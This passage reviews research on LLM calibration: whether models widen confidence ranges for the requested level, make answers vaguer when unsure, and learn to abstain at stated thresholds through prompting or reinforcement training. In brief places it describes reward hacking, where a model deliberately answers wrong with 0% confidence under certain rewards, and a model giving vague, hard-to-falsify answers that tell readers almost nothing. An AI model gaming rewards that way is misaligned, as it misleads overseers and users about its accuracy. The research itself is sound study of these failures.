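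A model that repeats the same range at every confidence level passes a check that only requires each higher-level range to contain the lower-level one. Strict nesting, which also requires the higher-level range to be larger, would fail such a model, but it doesn't show that the ranges widen enough to match the confidence requested.

### Ranges that ignore the level

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for a lower and an upper bound at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, with the level stated in the prompt. The 6,926 questions had numerical answers and came from financial reports, medical exams and MMLU, a general test. The table gives GPT-4o mini's coverage.

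| Questions | 60% requested | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning | 81.2% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Financial | 17.0% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 21.1% |

These results closely resemble the 65% example. Testing the medical questions at 60%, or MMLU at 80%, would have shown almost perfect coverage. A model that knows an exact answer can't give a range narrow enough to miss 40% of the time, so high coverage at a low requested level isn't a fault in itself. But coverage should still have risen between 60% and 95%, and it rose only on the financial questions, by a small amount.

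Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the requested level and the length of the range. This is weaker evidence because some true values were in the trillions, so the lengths vary so much between questions that the correlation could be near zero even if every range had doubled. An appendix that uses relative lengths supports the same conclusion.

Another of their results suggests that the ranges weren't nested either. For each medical question, they drew nine of GPT-4o mini's ranges at random from all levels and merged them, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The merged ranges had 81.8% coverage. If the ranges had been nested, each merged range would have matched the one from the highest level drawn, and coverage would have been about 60%. Merging three ranges from the same level also raised coverage, to about 71%, so at least some of the variation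 came from randomness between runs.

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues tested higher confidence levels with FermiEval, a benchmark released in October 2025. Its questions come from Science Olympiad contests and ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave each range as two whole-number powers of ten. They gave the 500 test questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which is called Grok 3 mini in the paper's text and Grok 4 Fast in its results table.

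The requested levels were 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The average across models at the 99% level was only 65%. Whole powers of ten are a coarse scale, so a model might reasonably give the same range at 95% and 99%, but not when the ranges at both levels miss more than a third of the answers.

The published losses can be compared with those of a model that gives the same ranges at every confidence level. If a model reused its 90% ranges at the 99% level, the penalty for each miss would be ten times as large and the widths would stay the same, so the average loss could rise at most tenfold.

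| Model | Loss at 90% | Highest possible loss if reused at 99% | Actual loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9 | 279 | 238 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 310 | 322 |
| Grok | 28.9 | 289 | 319 |

Claude and Grok would have done better at 99% confidence if they had repeated their 90% ranges. The differences are small and could come from a few huge misses, but the losses provide no evidence that either model benefited from adjusting its ranges.

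Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a "perception tunnel". They assume that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but that each query draws on only a slice of it. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position varies at random. A range spanning the middle 99% of the slice holds only 99% of β, so coverage can never exceed β. If β is 0.65 and the distribution is otherwise correct, coverage would be 58.5% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. GPT-4o mini's figures roughly match these.

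The theory's predictions fit less well at lower confidence levels. It predicts that coverage is proportional to the requested level, so a model with 60% coverage at the 95% level should have about 38% at the 60% level. On Bahaj and colleagues' medical questions, the same model's coverage was 60% at both levels. The questions differ from FermiEval's, but a simpler explanation for both results is that the model largely ignores the requested level. The theory's moving slice does fit the way GPT-4o mini's ranges shifted between runs. Adding a 50% level to FermiEval could distinguish the two explanations, because the theory predicts about 33% coverage there, while a fixed range would still give about 65%.

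Their main correction is conformal prediction, which widens the ranges using questions with known answers:

1. For each calibration question, measure how far the true value lies outside the model's range. The number is negative if it lies inside.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a 99% level and 500 calibration questions, take the 496th distance. In general, the position is (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of questions.
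4. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the corrected ranges have at least the requested coverage on average. The correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage and reduced their average loss by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at 99%. But the person applying the correction is the one adjusting the ranges to the confidence level. The correction doesn't change the ranges the model itself gives, and it applies the same extension to every question at a given level, however well the model knew the answer.

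GPT-4o mini's token probabilities seem to contain more information about its uncertainty than its written ranges do. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the most probable whole-number answers, adding answers until their combined probability exceeded the requested level. These ranges contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. They had a lower loss than the written ranges at 95% and 99%, but a higher loss at 90%, where the better coverage didn't justify the extra width.

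### Newer models widen their ranges too little

More recent models do better. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known after the models' training data ended, and the models could search a collection of older articles. None reached 90% coverage when asked for 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2 had 61.5%.

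The researchers also compared confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage grew. Similarly, the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' threshold experiment abstained more as the threshold rose but still answered too often.

Stating a level also improved the ranges compared with asking for a range without one. Coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval loss fell by about a third for both, so the gain in coverage was worth the cost in width. (Qin and Andriushchenko compute the loss on logarithms, so that a range from 10 to 20 counts as wide as one from 10 million to 20 million.)

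A model that gave more cautious answers whenever the prompt stated any percentage would improve in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the answers follow the specific number. The three-level comparison is better evidence that answers change with the confidence requested, though it covers only a narrow band of high levels.

The models also gave relatively wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, so width did partly reflect uncertainty. Coverage was lower for large quantities. Most models had over 80% coverage for values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% for values above 100,000.

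Ranges from data analysis have the same problem. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents analysed datasets to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both of the benchmark's exams. Each run had at most 7 such ranges on one exam and 34 on the other, so the figures for individual models are rough.

### Making an answer less specific

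A less specific answer works much like a wider range, since "1879" includes every date in that year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats every claim as the set of possibilities in which it would be true. A vaguer claim has a larger set. On this view, abstaining is the extreme case of vagueness, because "I don't know" allows every possible answer.

Their method uses the variation among a model's answers to decide how vague a claim should be. They asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters each question 100 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar answers to build a series of larger sets. GPT-4o then wrote a claim for each set, meant to cover the answers in it and exclude the others. They used calibration questions to find what share of the 100 answers a set had to include for its claim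 to be right as often as required.

For a question about where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the most specific answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but the still vaguer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. On new questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed region and close to its lower limit, so the method didn't make claims much vaguer than necessary. It also let the small model reach a higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, but this is little evidence that the small model knows more, because the grader accepted vaguer answers.

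The same Llama model did much worse when Jiang and colleagues prompted it to rewrite its own answer to reach a given level of confidence. It often jumped to nearly empty statements, for example by replacing a name with "someone". At low levels it dropped details it could have kept, and at high levels its answers often remained too specific.

Fine-tuning a model on the method's output helped. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, the trained model kept the full date when the prompt asked for a guess and gave only the year for "somewhat confident". For "confident", it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a typical or common birthdate. That answer would score well on correctness alone because it is hard to prove wrong, but it tells the reader almost nothing.

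### Scoring correctness and detail together

Goren and colleagues measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many entities a claim could describe. If N is the number of people in a database and n is the number who fit the claim, its information is

1 − log n / log N

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

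Selective abstraction divides a long answer into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. If a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then reassembles the text.

The researchers compared selective abstraction with deleting doubtful claims, using five models and two sets of questions. They measured the share of claims that a Wikipedia search didn't support, averaged over different amounts of retained information. On biographies, this error was 21% lower on average with selective abstraction than with deletion, and 36% lower for GPT-5.2. On questions about a wider range of subjects, it was 13% lower on average.

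In this method, a program compares each confidence with the threshold. Goren and colleagues also tried putting the threshold in prompts that asked the model to adjust its level of detail while answering or to revise its answer afterwards. Changing the threshold produced no meaningful trade-off between errors and information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar result with a much weaker model, so a lack of capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

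Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, combine correctness and detail in one score. A wrong answer scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a right answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on its detail. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and measure how far the answer narrows it:

Score for a right answer = log(1,000 / span of the answer in years) / log(1,000 / span of one day in years)

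By this formula, a correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. An answer that is right with probability p and would score G if correct has an expected score of pG − (1 − p). It beats abstaining only if p exceeds 1/(1 + G). Vaguer answers score less when correct, so this threshold rises from 50% for a day to 65% for a year and 85% for a century.

### Why the best fixed level of detail is the right comparison

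A model can raise its score by giving vaguer answers to every question, without taking its confidence into account. Suppose it has to say when three people were born. The table shows its chance of being right at each level of detail, with the expected score in brackets.

| Level of detail | Famous person | Less famous person | Obscure person | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% (0.90) | 40% (−0.20) | 5% (−0.90) | −0.07 |
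| Year | 98% (0.51) | 80% (0.23) | 30% (−0.54) | 0.07 |
| Century | 99% (0.17) | 95% (0.12) | 90% (0.06) | 0.12 |
| Best level for each person | Day | Year | Century | 0.40 |

A model that normally gives the day would raise its score from −0.07 to 0.12 by always giving the century. This would look like progress compared with its old behaviour, even though the model still gives the same level of detail for all three people. Only a score above 0.12 shows that the model benefits from matching the detail to the question.

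Ellinger and Groh make this comparison with a "best fixed cap". They take the original model's answers and reduce any that are more detailed than a chosen level, such as the year, to that level. They choose the level that scores highest on the test itself, which favours the cap and makes it a hard baseline to beat.

The comparison models were fine-tuned on their own sampled answers. For each question about a well-known person's birth or death, the researchers sampled 20 answers from a model and found the most detailed value that at least 16 shared. They then fine-tuned that model to give the value directly, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

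| Model | Dates: original | Dates: best fixed cap | Dates: fine-tuned | Places: original | Places: best fixed cap | Places: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters) | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

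Fine-tuning raised LFM2.5's score on dates by 77 points, but the baseline of cutting every answer to the century (the cap) would have raised it almost as much. Ministral and Qwen gained clearly more on dates from fine-tuning than from the cap. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because vague answers get full credit. The cap had the highest accuracy on dates for all four models, including 87% for LFM2.5, compared with 56% after fine-tuning.

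On places, the cap is too easy to beat for the three smaller models because it scores below zero. Always abstaining would score zero, so it would be a better fixed strategy. Compared with always abstaining, fine-tuning still helped, but by 5 to 12 points instead of 9 to 20. The fine-tuned models could also abstain on more questions than the original models could, so not all of their gain came from choosing a better level of detail.

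There is more direct evidence from three other sets of questions, on which all four fine-tuned models were more likely to make an answer vaguer when the original model's confidence was low. But this didn't guarantee better answers. On one of these sets, Ellinger and Groh found that Gemma often replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Its scores for dates and places were also lower than those of the best fixed cap.

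Gemma's score on places rose from 19.2 to 33.0, well above the cap, with a simple instruction to give the most detailed reliable answer and to become vaguer or abstain when unsure. On dates, it reached only 7.4. The same instruction slightly lowered LFM2.5's score on dates. A larger model may therefore be able to adjust how detailed its answers are without special training, at least on some questions.

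None of these prompts included a confidence level or a penalty, so the experiment tests only whether the level of detail follows the model's own confidence. Stating different penalties in the prompt would test whether it also follows a user's request. For the less famous person in the example, the best answer is the year if an error loses 1 point, the century if it loses 2, and "I don't know" if it loses 9.

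## Can training make answers follow a stated threshold?

Training can make a model abstain more often and can improve its stated confidence, but training one model to follow whichever threshold the prompt states is much harder. In most experiments, a model trained on several thresholds responded only weakly to the one in its prompt. The methods that worked better train a separate model for each penalty, or use a program to compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

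### How a scoring rule becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with high rewards more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward favours always answering, as scoring by accuracy does.

A common alternative gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues show in *TIAR* (2026) that this fixed penalty teaches a single threshold, 0.5. A model that learned it perfectly would still answer at 55% confidence when the stated threshold was 90%.

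Pan and colleagues' own method pushes the model harder towards abstaining on questions where most of its attempts fail. In the simplest version, the reward for abstaining becomes 1 − 2p. The threshold stays at 0.5, because 1 − 2p is larger than the average reward for answering, 2p − 1, exactly when p is below 0.5. They tested the method on many kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, but not at other thresholds.

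Two other designs could teach more. The first varies the threshold t from question to question, states it in the prompt, and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The model then has to use the stated threshold to earn the highest reward.

The second design has the model state a confidence c with each answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

Reward = y − (c − y)²

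*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for RLCR, a training method from MIT. The formula matches the earlier average over all thresholds, apart from its scale, so training doesn't need to mention any threshold. A program can compare c with t afterwards.

Without the first term, y, the reward would depend only on the squared error, and a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns about this shortcut. With both terms, a model that states its true chance p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its average reward rises as its answers become more likely to be correct.

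Replacing the squared error with the log score again rewards the model for being wrong on purpose when it is unsure. If its best answer has probability p of being correct, giving that answer with honest confidence earns an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is higher whenever p is below about 0.65.

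### A separate model for each penalty

After their penalty tests, Mohamadi and colleagues trained models, each with its own fixed penalty L. They first trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With L at 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L at 1, it abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. With L at 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

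They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the results on problems not used in training.

| Training penalty L | Break-even confidence | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
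| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The models mostly skipped the right problems. The L = 0 model solved only 33.6% of the problems that the L = 1 model skipped, compared with 88.5% of all problems. It solved 75.2% of the problems that the L = 10 model skipped, which is below the 91% needed to make answering worthwhile.

Each of these models has a fixed strategy, so the system responds to the penalty only because the operator chooses which model to use. The match between model and penalty can be approximate. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model at every penalty, the L = 2 model did slightly better at a penalty of 5 (0.571 points per problem) than the model trained for that penalty (0.561).

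Another set of models was trained on short medical exam questions and then tested on MedQA's long case descriptions. Models trained with a penalty of 1 answered 75.6% of the MedQA questions with 56.6% accuracy, those with a penalty of 2 answered 26.0% with 72.8% accuracy, and those with a penalty of 5 answered 5.6% with 85.7% accuracy. Each accuracy is above the break-even confidence for that penalty. The effect of training therefore carried over to a new question format, but both sets of questions were medical, so this test doesn't show whether it carries over to a new subject.

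### One model for every threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to replace the separate MATH models with one. During training, they drew the penalty L at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate was only 8 percentage points higher at the highest penalty than at the lowest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. The comparison covers only penalties used in training, which should be the easiest for a single model to adapt to.

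A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the one given the penalty in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues explain why training can produce a model that ignores the stated penalty. Its expected reward is the same as if the penalty were always 3.6, so it can earn a fairly good reward by learning one compromise for all five, and training doesn't necessarily teach it to adjust to each one.

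Wu, Liu and colleagues had even less success with the first of their three training strategies. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, drawing t from the full range from 0 to 1 and stating it in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. On a different set of competition problems, the model's abstention and error rates hardly changed with t. It abstained too often at t = 0, where it should always answer, and still gave some wrong answers at t = 1. Because training covered the full range, this experiment doesn't test thresholds the model hadn't seen in training.

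Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. A control model saw the same thresholds in its prompts, but its reward always used 0.75. If varying the reward with the stated threshold teaches a model to follow the prompt, only the first model should respond to the threshold.

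Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 only slightly reduced the share of questions answered, by 2.0 percentage points in the first model and 2.2 in the control. The first model scored higher on average, but it scored lower than the control in one of three training runs, and the difference could be due to chance. On a second set of factual questions, both models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might produce a stronger response.

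How training uses rewards may explain part of the problem. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, five right and three wrong. At t = 0.6, right answers earn 0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. At t = 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Training compares each response with the average of the others, and right answers earn one point more than wrong ones at both thresholds, so the model gets identical feedback. The threshold affects the comparison only if some of the eight responses are abstentions, so a model that rarely abstains rarely gets feedback on when to abstain.

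Moon avoided this problem by training on examples of the desired decision instead of rewards. Moon estimated OLMo 3's chance of answering each of about 2,300 trivia questions correctly, then trained the model to answer only when that estimate exceeded the threshold. Moon trained the first version on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and on prompts that told it always to answer. At the unseen threshold of 0.3, it answered 17% of the test questions, compared with 31% at 0.5, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold.

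A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did much better. It answered 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, which was not one of its training thresholds. The share of questions with inconsistent decisions across thresholds fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The second version also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two other thresholds not used in training, but not at 0.75.

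This is the best evidence here that one model can learn to follow thresholds between those it was trained on. But it comes from a single training run, and the extra thresholds meant 50% more training examples. The behaviour was also fragile, since adding a line that asked for a reply of a few words made the model answer 93% of the questions at 0.75. The first version also abstained on every question from SimpleQA Verified at 0.75 and 0.9, so there is little sign that its decisions would be useful on harder questions.

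### Training the confidence and applying the threshold later

Wu, Liu and colleagues' other two strategies leave the threshold out of training. In one, the model states a confidence and is trained with either the squared-error reward or a capped log score, which avoids the shortcut described above. The other uses the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. The critic's prediction for a finished answer serves as the confidence.

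Their main measure is the gain in the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table compares models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and gains.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain | Right answers per wrong answer at t = 0 | Same, over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.207 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
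| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.084 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Same, trained on squared error | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Same, using the critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 1.202 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The gain is a logarithm, so 0.802 means abstaining multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. (The 0.806 in the paper's abstract comes from a variant that states a confidence for each step of a solution and multiplies them.) The small trained model was clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 still had the higher ratio because it started from a much higher accuracy. On the scale of 1, t and 0 used earlier, GPT-5 averages 0.74 over all thresholds, compared with 0.62 for the model trained on squared error.

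Because the researchers applied the thresholds themselves, the method works at any threshold, but the model never has to follow one.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also gave SimpleQA's factual questions to the models trained only on mathematics. Training on squared error raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 and lowered the calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. They conclude that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge, and note that the calibration error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Gemini was also badly calibrated on this test, and the trained model got only 5.8% of the questions right. With a cut-off of 50% confidence, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, while always abstaining would be right on 94%. Training on mathematics helped the model rank its answers on the new subject, but its confidence was still far too high to compare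 with a threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their separate models. They trained another model on MATH with an RLCR reward and applied the break-even threshold for each penalty to its stated confidence. Without a penalty, the two approaches scored about the same. The separate model was ahead by 1.5 points per hundred problems at L = 1 and by 18.6 at L = 10.

A possible reason is that the RLCR model's stated confidences were unevenly spread. The model abstained on 13.2% of the problems at a threshold of 67%, 13.3% at 83% and 54.7% at 91%, so few of its confidences can have been between 67% and 83%, and many must have been between 83% and 91%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem. If a model states only 0.8 or 0.9, a strict threshold can't separate its best answers from its merely good ones. The paper adds a reward for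 varied confidence values, but variety helps only if better answers get higher values.

Training can also make a model state almost the same confidence for every answer. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to state the estimated chance of being right, two of the three resulting models stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), nearly all the confidence values in a small Gemma model's training examples were high, so the best it could learn to do was state 95% every time.

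Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Terven and colleagues did this with a copy of their Qwen model and used a program to withhold answers whose estimates fell below the threshold. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, this system answered 30.9% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. When it used the original model's calibrated estimates instead, it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. But on the second set of factual questions, the trained system still scored slightly lower than it would have by always abstaining.

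### What prompting changes without training

Prompting takes much less compute than training, and it can also reduce errors. In the I-CALM prompt, Zong and colleagues ask the model for its confidence, state points for answering and abstaining, and add principles such as telling the truth. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 56% with the full prompt and got 36% of those answers wrong. Without the points, it answered 76% and got 43% of those answers wrong.

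In the test described earlier, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 also lowered the error rate among the answers from 41.8% to 28.5%. Judging from the published rates, the share of questions answered fell from about 69% to 43%. In a broader test of five models on three sets of factual questions, adding a reward of 0.4 for abstaining led every model to withhold a larger share of its wrong answers on every set.

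A model can make fewer errors without following the stated points. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. With the full prompt, about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. It earned about 0.34 points per question, more than the 0.20 it would have earned by answering and abstaining as it did under the prompt without points, but less than the 0.4 for always abstaining. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't test whether a trained model can follow thresholds it hasn't seen, and all the questions were short and factual.

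Mohamadi and colleagues compared prompting and training more directly. Before any penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed their small medical model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. Models trained separately for those penalties abstained 46% of the time at a penalty of 1 and 93% of the time at 5.

### What trained confidence tracks

A program can apply any threshold to a model's trained confidence, but this works only if that confidence still tracks accuracy on users' questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this with ten open models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. They then tested each model on topics left out of training and on the other question sets, but they didn't test any thresholds.

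At first sight, training worked well. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But the confidence often followed something else more closely, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency. It is a form of sampling agreement that they calculated from the probabilities of the options instead of from repeated runs:

Agreement = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

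The agreement is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. The agreement is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but the probability of the right option is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

When one of the models trained on medical questions was tested on new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with agreement and 0.81 with accuracy. In the arithmetic test, the correlations were 0.84 with agreement and 0.99 with accuracy. That test was much closer to the training data, because its difficulty level lay between levels used in training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence tracked agreement again. Across all the test questions, confidence followed agreement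 more closely the further a question was from the training data.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models first learn to gauge how strongly they favour an answer, which works on any subject, and later learn how well they do on particular kinds of questions, which helps only with similar ones. The models had at most about 14 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

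Like the sampling agreement described earlier, confidence that tracks agreement misses errors that a model repeats. Models learn from text that contains falsehoods, and they can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. On many medical questions, the model in the example almost always chose the same wrong option, yet its predicted accuracy never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

Models may often repeat the same wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each question. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are small, but they show why a stricter threshold may not help. If a model repeats a false answer as reliably as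 a true one, a threshold high enough to block the false answer will also block the true one. An operator who moves a trained model to a new subject therefore needs to test it on questions from that subject with known answers.
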